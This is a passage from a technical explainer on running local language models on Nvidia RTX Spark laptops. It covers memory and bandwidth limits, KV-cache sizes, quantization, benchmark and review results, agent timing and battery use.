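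The buyer also needs memory for the text the model is working on, and for Windows and other open programs. Denneman's model grew from 24GB to 27GB when he loaded it, mostly because the software reserved room for 262,144 tokens of text. His machine then had about 34GB in use, so Linux and everything else took roughly 7GB. Windows with a browser open probably needs at least that much, so the estimates below allow 8GB.

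### The ceiling on writing speed

A model cannot write faster than the chip can fetch the parameters it needs for each token:

Tokens per second, at most = memory bandwidth (GB/s) ÷ GB read per token

The figures below are meant as upper limits, so they use 300GB/s, the highest memory bandwidth given for RTX Spark in unconfirmed press reports. At the DGX Spark's 273GB/s, they would all be 9% lower.

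| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Memory for parameters | Read per token | Ceiling, tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B | – | About 4 billion | 6.2GB | 3.1GB | 97 |
| Dense model at four bits | 70 billion | 70 billion | 35GB | 35GB | 8.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b at four bits | About 120 billion | 5.1 billion | 60GB | 2.6GB | 118 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B | 74 billion | 9 billion | 23.6GB | 2.9GB | 105 |

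A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. At 8.6 tokens a second, the tenant's 500-token summary would take almost a minute. If the model first reasoned for 5,000 tokens, she would wait nearly ten minutes more.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a mixture of experts. It needs far more memory than the dense model because any of its experts may be needed for the next token, so all of them must be held in memory. But for each token the chip reads only the 5.1 billion active parameters, about a fourteenth of what it reads for the dense model, so gpt-oss-120b can run much faster. A machine with a lot of fairly slow memory, like the 128GB version of RTX Spark, therefore suits large mixtures of experts much better than large dense models.

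The gap is smaller in practice, because OpenAI put only the experts into a four-bit format. It left the rest at 16 bits, including the attention layers, which every token uses. The file is about 65GB as a result, and the chip reads about 5GB per token instead of 2.6GB, which lowers the ceiling to about 60 tokens a second. That is still seven times as fast as the dense model. (Some downloadable versions shrink these other parts too.)

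NVIDIA (2026) released the small model in the first row in October for voice assistants and game characters, and lists RTX Spark among the hardware it runs on. The "4GB" at the end of its full name refers to graphics memory. According to a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *NVIDIA, 4GB VRAM에서 동작하는 대화형 에이전트용 소형 모델 Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B* (2026), Nvidia measured graphics memory use of between 3.1GB and 5.0GB, while the file is 6.18GB. The difference probably consists of large lookup tables that an ordinary gaming PC can leave in its main memory. An RTX Spark laptop has only one memory, so the whole file counts toward the memory used. Even so, a 24GB laptop would have about 10GB to spare after Windows and the model.

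Real speeds are lower than these ceilings, sometimes much lower. Programs on GB10 machines get only about three-quarters of the rated bandwidth, and the chip also needs time to do the arithmetic and unpack the compressed parameters. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt on One RTX 3090* (Bartlett, 2026) reports about 90 tokens a second for the 74-billion-parameter Bolt on an older Nvidia graphics card with 936GB/s of bandwidth. The formula gives that card a ceiling of about 325 tokens a second.

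### How Nvidia gets 74 billion parameters into "24GB"

Nvidia promoted the model Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB at the launch of the laptops. At four bits per parameter, 74 billion parameters take 37GB, so the 24GB in the model's name seems impossible.

Nvidia stores most of the model in about two bits per parameter. Most of the experts are in a format called IQ2_XXS, which averages 2.06 bits, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Bolt*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that makes software for running and training models. The format handles parameters in groups of eight. For each group, it stores the plus and minus signs and the number of one of 256 preset patterns. Larger groups share a scale. Nvidia used NVFP4 for another type of layer, called Mamba, and about eight bits per parameter for the output layer, which chooses the next token.

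If every parameter took 2.06 bits, the file would be 19GB. Some parts are stored more precisely, which brings it to 23.6GB, or an average of about 2.55 bits per parameter. (Bartlett gives 22.02GB, evidently for the same file measured in binary gigabytes.) The chip uses the more precise parts for every token, so it probably reads more than the 2.9GB in the table, which assumes the average. If all the active parameters took 4.5 bits, the maximum speed would be about 60 tokens a second.

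According to Nvidia's model card, which Bartlett quotes, the company designed Bolt to need less than 24GB with 128K (131,072) tokens of context. Bartlett's test supports this. With room for that much context, his 24GB card still had 2.3GB free. But almost nothing else was using the card's memory, and about 2GB of the model stayed in the PC's main memory. On an RTX Spark laptop, the model would share one pool of memory with everything else, and with its full context it would need about 25GB.

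The "24GB" model does not fit on a 24GB RTX Spark laptop. Nvidia's table of recommended settings starts with graphics cards of at least 32GB, and Gibson reported that the company offers Bolt for "supported RTX Spark configurations", which implies that some are not supported. Unsloth suggests a minimum of 32GB to run Nvidia's version with short texts, and 48GB to 64GB to run it comfortably. Unsloth has also compressed some of the experts further to make a 20.7GB version, which it lists for 24GB machines. That would leave about 3GB for Windows and everything else, which isn't realistic.

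Unsloth's software also loads a small draft model by default to guess tokens ahead, which takes another 1GB to 2GB.

### What the context adds

Language models take each new token and compare it with the earlier ones. The layers that do this are called attention layers. For every token, each of them calculates a "key", which later tokens use to judge whether the earlier token is relevant, and a "value", which holds the information they take from it. These numbers don't change as the text grows, so the software saves them instead of calculating them again. The saved numbers are called the KV cache:

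Bytes per token = 2 × attention layers × KV heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Heads are separate comparisons that a layer makes in parallel, and the KV heads are the ones whose keys and values the software has to save. Multiplying the result by the number of tokens gives the size of the whole cache.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a dense model from 2024, has 80 attention layers with 8 KV heads each. For every token, each head stores a key of 128 numbers and a value of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, each token takes about 328,000 bytes of memory. The tenant's 13,000-token contract would add 4.3GB to the 35GB of parameters, and 131,072 tokens would add 43GB, more than the parameters take.

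Bolt needs much less. Bartlett found that only 8 of its 88 layers are attention layers, each with 2 KV heads of 128 numbers. The cache therefore takes 8,192 bytes per token, or 1.07GB for 131,072 tokens, and the software reported exactly that when he ran the model. Another 40 layers are Mamba layers, which keep a running summary of the text instead of a record of every token. The summary took about 170MB at both 32,768 and 131,072 tokens. Bartlett calculates that the cache would be 11 times as large if all 88 layers used attention.

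A long text also slows the model down, since the chip has to read the cache as well as the parameters for each new token. With 131,072 tokens in the Llama model's cache, the chip would have to read 78GB per token, and the model's maximum speed on RTX Spark would fall from 8.6 tokens a second to 3.8. Bolt slows down far less, and on Bartlett's card it generated 91 tokens a second after 4,096 tokens of text and 82 after 102,400.

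Users can quantize the cache too. Storing it in about eight bits per number nearly halved its size in Bartlett's test, but Bolt generated only 61 tokens a second after the long text. He ran each long test only once. Quantizing Bolt's cache is not worth the slowdown, because it saves only half a gigabyte. For the Llama model it would save about 20GB at full length, which might determine whether the model fits.

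### Can it handle a million tokens?

When Nvidia announced RTX Spark in June, it promised that the machines would run 120-billion-parameter models with up to 1 million tokens of context, or about 1,500 pages of text. It didn't specify a model or a precision, so testing the claim requires choosing suitable ones.

The model could be Nvidia's own Nemotron 3 Super, released in March 2026, but it can't be gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI built for at most 131,072 tokens. Nvidia lists Nemotron 3 Super with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, and a mixture of Mamba and attention layers. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a smaller Nvidia model of this type that supports a million tokens, as does Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, another smaller model of this type, released in August.

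The size of Super's cache depends on how many attention layers it has. Unsloth describes Bolt as a compressed version of Super VL, which is presumably a relative of Nemotron 3 Super that can also process images. If Super has the same attention layers as Bolt, its cache would take 8.2GB for a million tokens. Its parameters would take 60GB at exactly four bits, or 67.5GB in NVFP4, so the total would be about 76GB at most. This would fit easily on a 128GB machine, even with 8GB set aside for Windows.

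If all 88 layers used attention, the cache alone would take 90GB and the total would be at least 150GB, too much for any RTX Spark PC. For Llama 3.1 70B, the cache for a million tokens would take 328GB. Nvidia's claim is therefore believable for models with few attention layers, and only on the 128GB machines.

A text that fits in memory can still be slow to use. At the DGX Spark's reading speed in Ozaki's run, a million tokens would take 22 minutes to read. The actual time would probably be longer, because attention requires more computation as the text grows. Super would then generate at most about 21 tokens a second, compared with 50 for a short text. Someone who asks many questions about the same document could save the cache and reuse it, but the initial wait is long for a single question.

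### How much memory Windows allows

Windows has traditionally let a graphics processor without its own memory use up to half of the computer's memory. On RTX Spark, that would be 12GB of 24GB, 16GB of 32GB, 32GB of 64GB and 64GB of 128GB.

Under the old limit of half the memory, the 65GB gpt-oss-120b file would not fit even on the largest machine, which has 128GB. Microsoft has not said how far it raised the limit for RTX Spark. Nvidia advertises 3D scenes of up to 90GB on these PCs, which suggests the graphics processor can use at least 90GB of the 128GB. It is less clear whether the smaller machines benefit, because Microsoft says the change increases the memory available on "high-memory systems". If the old limit still applies to a 32GB laptop, Bolt is far too large for the memory its graphics processor can use.

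Microsoft has been working on a feature that lets users change how a PC splits its shared memory, which Windows otherwise does automatically. TechSpot reported that the feature was hidden in an experimental version of Windows 11 from August 17. Windows Central's *Windows 11 will soon let you control unified memory* describes it as a way to reserve memory for graphics and AI, partly to prevent crashes when a program runs out.

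A model that exceeds the limit can still run if the software runs some of its layers on the main processor. With unified memory, this slows the model less than it would on a gaming PC. But the Arm cores do far less arithmetic per second than the GPU, so long prompts would take much longer to process.

The table below allows 8GB for Windows and other programs, and assumes that Windows lets the graphics processor use as much of the remaining memory as the model needs. If Windows limited the graphics processor to half of the laptop's memory, the 30-billion-parameter model in NVFP4 would be just too big for a 32GB laptop, and the dense 70-billion-parameter model would not fit on a 64GB one.

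| Laptop memory | Left for AI | What fits | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24GB | 16GB | Bolt E4B; models of up to about 20 billion parameters at four bits | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (30 billion) in NVFP4; Bolt 74B |
| 32GB | 24GB | Lightning in NVFP4; Bolt 74B only with short texts and almost nothing else open | Dense 70 billion at four bits |
| 64GB | 56GB | Bolt 74B with its full 128K context; dense 70 billion at four bits with a text the length of the contract | gpt-oss-120b; Llama 3.1 70B with 128K of context |
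| 128GB | 120GB | gpt-oss-120b; Nemotron 3 Super at four bits, probably with a million tokens; Llama 3.1 70B at four bits with 128K of context | Dense 70 billion at 16 bits |

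## How fast do the laptops run AI models in independent tests?

Most reviewers who tried the first RTX Spark laptops in October 2026 thought they ran AI models well. With a dense model of 27 billion parameters, a buyer can expect about 13 tokens, or roughly ten words, a second, more than twice as fast as most people read. That figure comes from compact desktops with the same chip, but a laptop with enough power should come close, because generating text depends mainly on memory. Laptops will probably be further behind the desktops in reading long prompts and making images, which depend on arithmetic.

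### The first reviews

The headline of Tom's Hardware's *We test the RTX Spark Superchip in Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra* gives the usual verdict, that the platform "impresses in local AI" but is weaker in games. Its reviewer, Jeffrey Kampman, had already tested the closely related DGX Spark. Chiappetta (2026) called the chip's graphics and AI performance "class-leading" in *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Laptop Benchmarks*. Killian listed excellent local AI performance first among the strengths of HP's OmniBook Ultra 16.

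TechRadar's *After more than a week of living and breathing Nvidia's RTX Spark* was also favorable. Windows Central's *Absolutely everything I learned while testing RTX Spark for a week* called the chip a beast, "but not at everything".

German reviewers largely agreed. TweakPC's *Nvidia RTX Spark im Test* (2026), a summary of the first German tests, found the platform interesting for local AI in particular because of its "up to 96GB" of unified memory. The laptops come with up to 128GB, so 96GB is probably the share that Windows lets the graphics processor use. If so, Microsoft raised the limit from half of the memory to three-quarters, which is enough for the 65GB gpt-oss-120b file. The German testers thought a PC with an Intel or AMD processor and a separate graphics card was much better value for games and ordinary programs.

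The long-running Windows news site Thurrott was far more negative. After a detailed test, it called RTX Spark a great disappointment and found practically no convincing argument for the new AI platform, according to TweakPC's *Nvidia RTX Spark kassiert vernichtendes Urteil im ersten Praxistest* (2026). This does not have to conflict with the good AI results, because a buyer who has no use for a large local model pays for the chip's main strength but gets little from it.

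The favorable reviews mostly describe very expensive machines. Tom's Hardware and Windows Central both reviewed the top configuration of the Surface Laptop Ultra, and Killian's HP cost more than $6,000. The cheapest Surface has a sixth fewer graphics cores and 24GB of memory, so it would be slower at reading prompts and could not load many of the models that make the 128GB machines attractive.

The reviewers also had little time, and some were briefed on the platform. Kampman flew to San Francisco for a briefing and returned with the Surface. TechRadar's reviewer attended Nvidia's event there and got a personal walk-through of what the chip could do. Companies choose demonstrations that suit their products, and a reviewer with a week to test a new kind of PC may well start with those, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

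An embargo limited what some reviewers could publish at launch. On October 15, Windows Central could report the chip's performance, but not the Surface's battery life or how it handled heat. Tom's Guide tested the same laptop for *I’m benchmarking Nvidia RTX Spark LIVE* and also had to withhold its opinion of the hardware. These omissions are serious for AI work because a thin laptop can be fast for a few minutes and then slow down as it gets hot, and an agent may keep the chip busy for much longer than a short benchmark does.

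### Speeds measured on the same chip

StorageReview tested the N1X in two compact desktops, with results that are easy to compare with other hardware. It ran Qwen3.8 27B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in llama.cpp, the free program underneath many local AI apps. The model was in Q4_K_M, a common format that averages a little under five bits per parameter. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) collected the speeds for a single request:

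| Machine | Memory bandwidth | System and llama.cpp version | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASUS ProArt GR1X (RTX Spark) | About 300GB/s, unconfirmed | Windows, CUDA | 13.1 |
| MSI EdgeMesa N (RTX Spark) | About 300GB/s, unconfirmed | Windows, CUDA | 13.0 |
| Dell with GB10, 64GB | 273GB/s | Linux, CUDA | 11.0 |
| Dell with GB10, 128GB | 273GB/s | Linux, CUDA | 11.2 |
| Corsair FlexPrime V20C (Intel Arc Pro B70 graphics card) | 608GB/s | Linux, SYCL | 19.8 |

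(SYCL is a programming standard that Intel uses for its graphics processors, as Nvidia uses CUDA.)

The Corsair machine is faster because its graphics card has twice the bandwidth. At nearly five bits per parameter, the model takes up about 16.4GB, so at 300GB/s RTX Spark could generate at most 18 tokens a second. The ASUS desktop reached 72% of that rate, reading about 215GB a second from memory. GB10 owners had measured slightly less, which is consistent with press reports that RTX Spark has faster memory than the DGX Spark.

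StorageReview's comparison of two RTX Spark desktops with the Dell and Corsair machines is not conclusive, because the tests were not identical. StorageReview gave the Dell and Corsair machines prompts of 8,192 tokens but did not state the prompt length for the RTX Spark desktops. A shorter prompt would have made the RTX Spark desktops look somewhat faster.

These figures may understate how fast the machines write, because tests of this kind often divide the number of tokens written by the length of the whole request, including the time the model spends reading the prompt. The 64GB Dell wrote 1,024 tokens at 11 a second, which takes 93 seconds. If ten of those seconds went on reading, it wrote at about 12.3 tokens a second, and comparisons with other machines depend partly on how fast each one reads.

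The desktop results are still useful for laptop buyers. The desktops ran Windows and kept up with the Linux machines, so Windows does not seem to slow text generation much. One of the two Dells had twice as much memory as the other, but they were almost equally fast, because extra memory doesn't speed up a model that already fits. StorageReview found no difference between them until a model needed more than the 58.8GB available on the one with less memory.

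A 32GB laptop could run this version of Qwen3.8 27B, with about 7GB left for the text being processed after accounting for Windows. On a 24GB laptop, Windows leaves 16GB, which is slightly too little for the model. The buyer could compress the model to three bits per parameter, which would reduce it to about 10GB. That version might generate text faster, at perhaps 20 tokens a second, because the chip would have less data to read from memory. But rounding the parameters so heavily is likely to make the model's answers worse.

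### Reading and writing speeds compared

Bartlett (2026), in *Your GPU Is Mostly Waiting*, tested a 27-billion-parameter model on his RTX 3090, a graphics card from 2020. The card processed a 4,100-token prompt at 1,540 tokens a second and generated text at about 44, so prompt processing was about 35 times as fast.

His card also shows how much speed RTX Spark loses by using slower memory. The RTX 3090 has 936GB/s of bandwidth, about three times as much as RTX Spark, and it generated text a little over three times as fast as the ASUS desktop. The comparison is rough because the two tests may have used different models and settings. Still, a six-year-old card can generate text much faster than the new chip if the model fits in the card's 24GB of memory.

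RTX Spark is better equipped for reading. In 2025 Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog about language models, discussed figures for the DGX Spark from EXO, a company whose software divides a model among several computers. EXO gave the machine 100 teraflops of arithmetic and 273GB/s of bandwidth, and judged it better suited to reading than to writing. (The 100 teraflops is far below the petaflop in Nvidia's advertisements because it refers to more precise numbers than FP4.)

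Those two figures give rough limits for the 27-billion-parameter model. Each prompt token takes about 54 billion operations, so at 100 teraflops the laptop could process at most 1,850 prompt tokens a second, while it could generate at most 17 tokens a second. The exact prompt-processing limit depends on the number format, and real software reaches only part of it, but the gap between the two rates is large enough to explain why the same computer can seem fast on one task and slow on another.

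Tom's Hardware found the same pattern when it tested the DGX Spark against a desktop with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 (Strix Halo) chip. The AMD chip also has unified memory, and its bandwidth of 256GB/s is only slightly lower than the DGX Spark's, but it is much weaker at the arithmetic that AI models need.

The reviewers ran five models in llama.cpp, three dense and two mixtures of experts. The DGX Spark was much faster than the AMD machine at reading prompts and generally faster at generating text. The two were closest in generation speed with Google's dense Gemma 3 27B, because both were slowed by fetching so many parameters for each token, and Nvidia's extra computing power helped little. The DGX Spark is the older Linux desktop and has a higher power limit than the laptops, so these results are a better guide to which tasks suit the design than to how much faster a laptop would be than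 an AMD machine.

The DGX Spark's lead over the AMD machine grew with longer texts, which require a computer to fetch more data and do more arithmetic. In Tom's Hardware's test with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b, the AMD machine took twice as long as the DGX Spark to write the same amount at the longest contexts. The difference would be much less noticeable to someone who mostly asks short questions than to someone who works with contracts or large amounts of code.

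### How software can make the same chip faster

The hardware can run models faster than it did in StorageReview's tests. In OpenZeka's September 2026 tutorial *Qwen3.8-27B on DGX Spark*, a single DGX Spark generates 48 tokens a second with the same model that ran at 11 on the Dells.

The machine reached 48 tokens a second without faster memory by using speculative decoding, in which a small draft model, here DFlash2, guesses upcoming tokens. The main model takes about 15.2GB in NVFP4 format, so at 273GB/s a chip that read all of it for each token could write at most 18 tokens a second. Reaching 48 required an average of at least 2.7 tokens for each pass through the parameters.

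Bartlett likewise found that the improvements that worked on his card were those that produced more than one token per read from memory. He concluded that a recent gain in speed came from multi-token prediction, in which the model itself predicts several tokens ahead, and not from llama.cpp's new version 1.0. Updating the program without turning on multi-token prediction would therefore not help.

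Nvidia has reported similar gains for its own model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Reports Nemotron Speed Gains With DSpark on DGX Spark* (2026) gives the results for a 64GB DGX Spark with and without a feature called DSpark:

| Test | Tokens a second without DSpark | With DSpark | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, a set of programming problems | 73.4 | 126.9 | 73% |
| SpeedBench 1K | 73.3 | 108.5 | 48% |
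| SpeedBench 2K | 72.8 | 105.3 | 45% |

The gain was largest for programming, as one would expect if DSpark also works by guessing ahead. The typical wait for the first token rose by at most 2.1 milliseconds, too little to notice.

Even without DSpark, Lightning generated text more than six times as fast as Qwen3.8 27B on the Dells. Both models have around 30 billion parameters, but Lightning is a mixture of experts. An RTX Spark owner who finds a model too slow could try a mixture of experts before concluding that the laptop is the problem.

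These Nemotron figures come from Nvidia, and at least one of its older figures for the DGX Spark is hard to believe. Nvidia reported a peak of 82,739 tokens a second in full fine-tuning (further training of all a model's parameters) on what it called a "Llama 3.2B model". Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. With 3.2 billion parameters, that speed would require about 1.6 petaflops, more than the chip's theoretical peak in its fastest format. Even the smallest Llama 3.2 model, with 1.2 billion parameters, would need about 600 teraflops, far more than the chip can do at the precision normally used for training. Nvidia probably counted the tokens in some unusual way.

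It is also unclear how easily laptop owners can reach the fastest of these speeds. OpenZeka ran SGLang, a program designed mainly for Linux servers, in a container. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run. On a Windows laptop, this setup would usually require running Linux inside Windows. Someone who downloads a simple chat app will probably get speeds closer to StorageReview's, unless the app turns on a draft model automatically.

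### How long would an agent take?

Suppose the tenant asks her agent whether the landlord may raise the rent. The agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. It then reads the 13,000-token contract and 4,000 tokens of local rules. In six steps, it writes 3,000 tokens, including its reasoning, commands and a letter to the landlord.

Most of the wait comes from those 3,000 tokens, although the agent reads seven times as many:

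| Model and machine | Tokens written a second | Time to write 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B in llama.cpp, ASUS RTX Spark desktop | 13.1 | 3 minutes 49 seconds |
| Qwen3.8 27B with a draft model, DGX Spark | 48 | 1 minute 3 seconds |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, DGX Spark | 72.8 | 41 seconds |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning with DSpark, DGX Spark | 105.3 | 28 seconds |

The reading time depends more on the laptop's power limit. A cautious guess for Qwen3.8 27B is 600 tokens a second, a third of the rough limit calculated above. The agent would then need 37 seconds to read everything, and the whole task would take nearly four and a half minutes in the slowest case. At half that reading speed, the total would be about five minutes.

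This assumes that the software saves the KV cache between steps, so the model reads each piece of text only once. If the model started from the beginning at every step, it might read about 96,000 tokens instead of 22,000, which would add two minutes. Some agent programs cause rereading by changing something near the beginning of the prompt, such as the current time, so the model has to read everything after the change again.

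A four-minute wait is fine for a letter that the tenant would have spent an hour on. It is more annoying if the agent misunderstands her and has to start over. Longer reasoning can also greatly increase these estimates. At 13.1 tokens a second, another 10,000 tokens of reasoning adds almost 13 minutes.

### Images and video

Tom's Hardware also tested the DGX Spark with Flux.2 Klein 9B, an image model with nine billion parameters. The test used ComfyUI, a popular program for running such models. After the first run, which includes loading the model, each new image took just over 60 seconds. The AMD machine took four times as long.

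The DGX Spark also made short 720p videos with the LTX-2 model in just over three minutes each. On the AMD machine, the same job failed with errors that froze ComfyUI or crashed the whole desktop. AMD may have fixed this since, but it illustrates why people pay extra for CUDA. New models often work on Nvidia hardware the day they come out.

An RTX Spark laptop will probably take longer than a GB10, because its chip gets at most 80 watts in sustained use instead of 140. In the petaflop test described earlier, a GB10 ran at about 2.6GHz. If a laptop could hold only 2GHz, an image that takes the GB10 60 seconds would take about 78 seconds with the larger laptop chip and 94 with the smaller one, and a video that takes the GB10 three minutes would take about four. The actual clock speed will depend on the laptop's cooling and the power mode its owner chooses.

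### Power, heat and noise

Running a model for a long time is hard on a thin laptop, and the evidence on how well these laptops handle it is weaker. Killian listed "cool and quiet operation" among the strengths of the HP, a 16-inch laptop with the N1X, which is encouraging. But thinner or smaller laptops may behave differently, and the same chip can have a power limit anywhere from 45 to 80 watts.

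In tests by Tom's Hardware, the DGX Spark and the AMD machine used about the same energy to generate 4,096 tokens with gpt-oss-20b when the context was empty. At the longest contexts, the AMD machine used twice as much energy per token because it took twice as long.

If one machine takes twice as long as another and uses twice the energy, both draw about the same power. The AMD machine drew about 112 watts while running language models, so the DGX Spark probably did too. Tom's Hardware found that the DGX Spark used about 35 watts when idle, which leaves roughly 77 watts for running the model. An RTX Spark laptop at its 80-watt limit may therefore write text at close to full speed. At 45 watts it might not, and reading prompts would probably slow down more than writing.

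The same reasoning applies on battery, since many laptops reduce the chip's power when unplugged. If the chip does arithmetic more slowly, the model can still write at a similar speed as long as the memory runs at full speed. If the laptop slows the memory as well, the model will write more slowly too.

The battery also limits how much an agent can do. At 80 watts and 13.1 tokens a second, Qwen3.8 27B would use about 6 joules per token (a joule is one watt for one second). The tenant's task, including the reading, would take about 6 watt-hours, or 6% of the 99.9Wh battery in the ASUS ProArt P16. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a mixture of experts, generates 73 tokens a second and would use about 1.1 joules per token at the same power. A mixture of experts therefore saves battery as well as time.

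An agent that kept the chip at 80 watts would empty the P16's battery in about 75 minutes, or sooner with the screen on.

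## How good are the models that fit, compared with those in the cloud?

No RTX Spark laptop can run a frontier model, meaning one of the strongest models of its time. The best model that fits on a 128GB machine is probably at least eight months behind the best cloud models, and the best one that fits on a 64GB machine may be more than a year behind. Both models can still do a lot of everyday work, especially when the user supplies the text to work on.

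Huang promised "frontier models" in June. The launch text that Gibson reported in October promised "large language models", which is accurate.

### Why the strongest models stay in the cloud

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 on servers, so a laptop can't run these models however much memory it has. The closest thing to a downloadable frontier model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reports that on October 23 it had 55 points on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently. Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, and GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each had 53.

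Kimi K3.1 Pro is far too big for a laptop. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, says it has 3 trillion parameters and is a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, says Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Further training doesn't normally add parameters, so the 3 trillion is probably rounded up. At four bits each, 2.8 trillion parameters take 1,400GB, about 11 times the memory of the largest RTX Spark PC. Even at one bit each, they would take 350GB, which is still more than that PC has.

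### The models that do fit

When Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, it compared the model with several others that suit these machines. The scores below come from *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (NVIDIA, 2026). Terminal-Bench 2.1 measures how well a model does jobs through a computer's command line, BrowseComp how well it finds facts that are hard to find on the web, AA-LCR how well it answers questions about long documents, and AA-Omniscience how many facts it knows without looking them up.

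| Model | Laptop memory | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | BrowseComp | AA-LCR | AA-Omniscience | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (120 billion) | 128GB | 61.9% | 71.5% | 68.8% | 26.0% | – |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt (74 billion) | 64GB | 51.0% | 66.8% | 64.1% | 16.9% | 84 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 32GB | 44.4% | 48.7% | 61.1% | 19.5% | 97 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 32GB | 37.2% | 26.3% | 57.6% | 22.2% | 101 |
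| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (30 billion) | 32GB | 23.5% | 36.8% | 49.2% | 16.6% | – |

Nvidia measured the speeds on a 128GB Surface Laptop Ultra, using four-bit versions of Qwen and Gemma and a method of guessing tokens ahead for every model. The accuracy comparison is less even, because Bolt's scores are for the two-bit version that people would run, while the other models ran at 16 bits. Despite this disadvantage, Bolt beat Qwen on 11 of Nvidia's 14 tests.

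One of those wins is doubtful. On MCP-Atlas, which tests how well a model uses outside tools, Bolt got 52.2% and Qwen 51.2%. But the published score for Qwen is 62.8%, which Nvidia couldn't reproduce.

The detailed table of scores also leaves out Qwen3.8 27B, a newer model that Nvidia included in its speed test. Qwen3.8 generated only 28 tokens a second on the Surface. It took over 17 minutes to replay recorded agent sessions, compared with 10 for Bolt and less than 8 for Qwen 3.6. Even so, Nvidia reported in August that Perplexity had chosen a specially trained version of Qwen3.8 27B as the local model for its agent.

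For a 128GB machine, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL looks like the best choice of these. Its four-bit version runs on a single DGX Spark and accepts up to a million tokens, according to gen-ai.news' *NVIDIA Releases Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a 120B Open Multimodal Agent Model* (2026), so the largest RTX Spark PCs should be able to run it too. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is about the same size but dated. In June the AI bench (2026) listed it at 33 points on the Intelligence Index, six fewer than Google's Gemma 4 31B, which has a quarter of the parameters and would fit on a 32GB laptop at four bits.

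The choice of models is much poorer on a 24GB laptop. Nvidia's own option is the small Bolt E4B, a further-trained version of Google's Gemma 4 E4B. Nvidia advertises that it writes up to about 80% fewer tokens than its peers, which would make it feel quick. *NVIDIA, 4GB VRAM에서 동작하는 대화형 에이전트용 소형 모델 Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B* points out that this figure comes from a comparison with a Qwen model that reasons at length before answering. Bolt E4B writes 14% fewer tokens than the Gemma model it is based on.

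### How Nvidia made Bolt

Nvidia designed the larger Bolt for agents that run on a PC while its owner uses other programs. It released the model on October 15, the day before the laptops went on sale. The license, OpenMDW-1.1, is permissive and allows commercial use. The model accepts images and video as well as text, but the part that processes images and video takes 1.7GB on top of the advertised 24GB.

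Bolt is a cut-down version of Super VL, which has 512 experts in each of its 40 expert layers. Nvidia ranked the experts by importance and trained a small network to set how many to remove from each layer, given the memory available. Between 240 and 496 experts remain in each layer, many of them narrower than before, and each token now uses 9 experts instead of 22.

Cutting parts out of a model damages it, so Nvidia repaired the smaller model by distillation, which trains a smaller model to give the same probabilities for the next token as a larger one. The training used 120 billion tokens and took about 64 hours on 128 data-center graphics processors. The smaller model averaged 54.7 over nine tests, compared with 57.6 for Super VL.

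Further training, partly on practice tasks with simulated tools, raised the MCP-Atlas score from about 48% to 56%. Finally, Nvidia quantized the experts to about two bits, shrinking the model from 148GB to 22.1GB.

Bolt's benchmark scores may overstate how well it does on work unlike the benchmarks. Part of its training text was synthetic material, generated by Kimi K3, that targeted particular benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.1, AA-LCR and GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Nvidia then used the same benchmarks to compare Bolt with other models. This doesn't mean that Bolt had seen the test questions, and other developers probably do similar things.

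There is little independent evidence of Bolt's quality. Bartlett had it classify 47 requests of the kind his own agent receives, and it tied with the smaller model he used for comparison. The task was easy and reasoning was turned off, so the result doesn't show much about how Bolt handles hard problems. But it suggests that a buyer who only needs simple sorting can use a smaller, faster model.

### What quantization costs

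Nvidia published scores for Bolt both before and after the reduction to two bits, which shows the cost of quantization quite directly:

| Test | 16 bits | About 2 bits | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 88.8% | 86.4% | −2.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 53.9% | 51.0% | −3.0 |
| BrowseComp | 70.0% | 66.8% | −3.3 |
| AA-LCR | 67.4% | 64.1% | −3.3 |
| WebArena (using websites) | 50.3% | 50.9% | +0.6 |
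| AA-Omniscience | 21.8% | 16.9% | −4.9 |

Three points is a small loss for a model that takes up 85% less memory, but on factual knowledge Bolt lost more than a fifth of its correct answers.

Bolt did become more cautious. Of every 100 questions in AA-Omniscience, the two-bit version answers about 17 correctly and 32 wrongly, and declines to answer the other 51. The 16-bit version gets 34 wrong. Gemma 4 26B-A4B answers more questions correctly than Bolt, but it is much less suitable for someone who can't check its answers, because it gets about 67 wrong and declines only 11.

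These losses are small because Nvidia trained the model again after rounding its parameters. The two-bit model practiced on 26 billion tokens, with the 16-bit version as its teacher. At each token the training measured how far the two models' probabilities overlapped:

Loss = 1 − (sum of the smaller probabilities ÷ sum of the larger probabilities)

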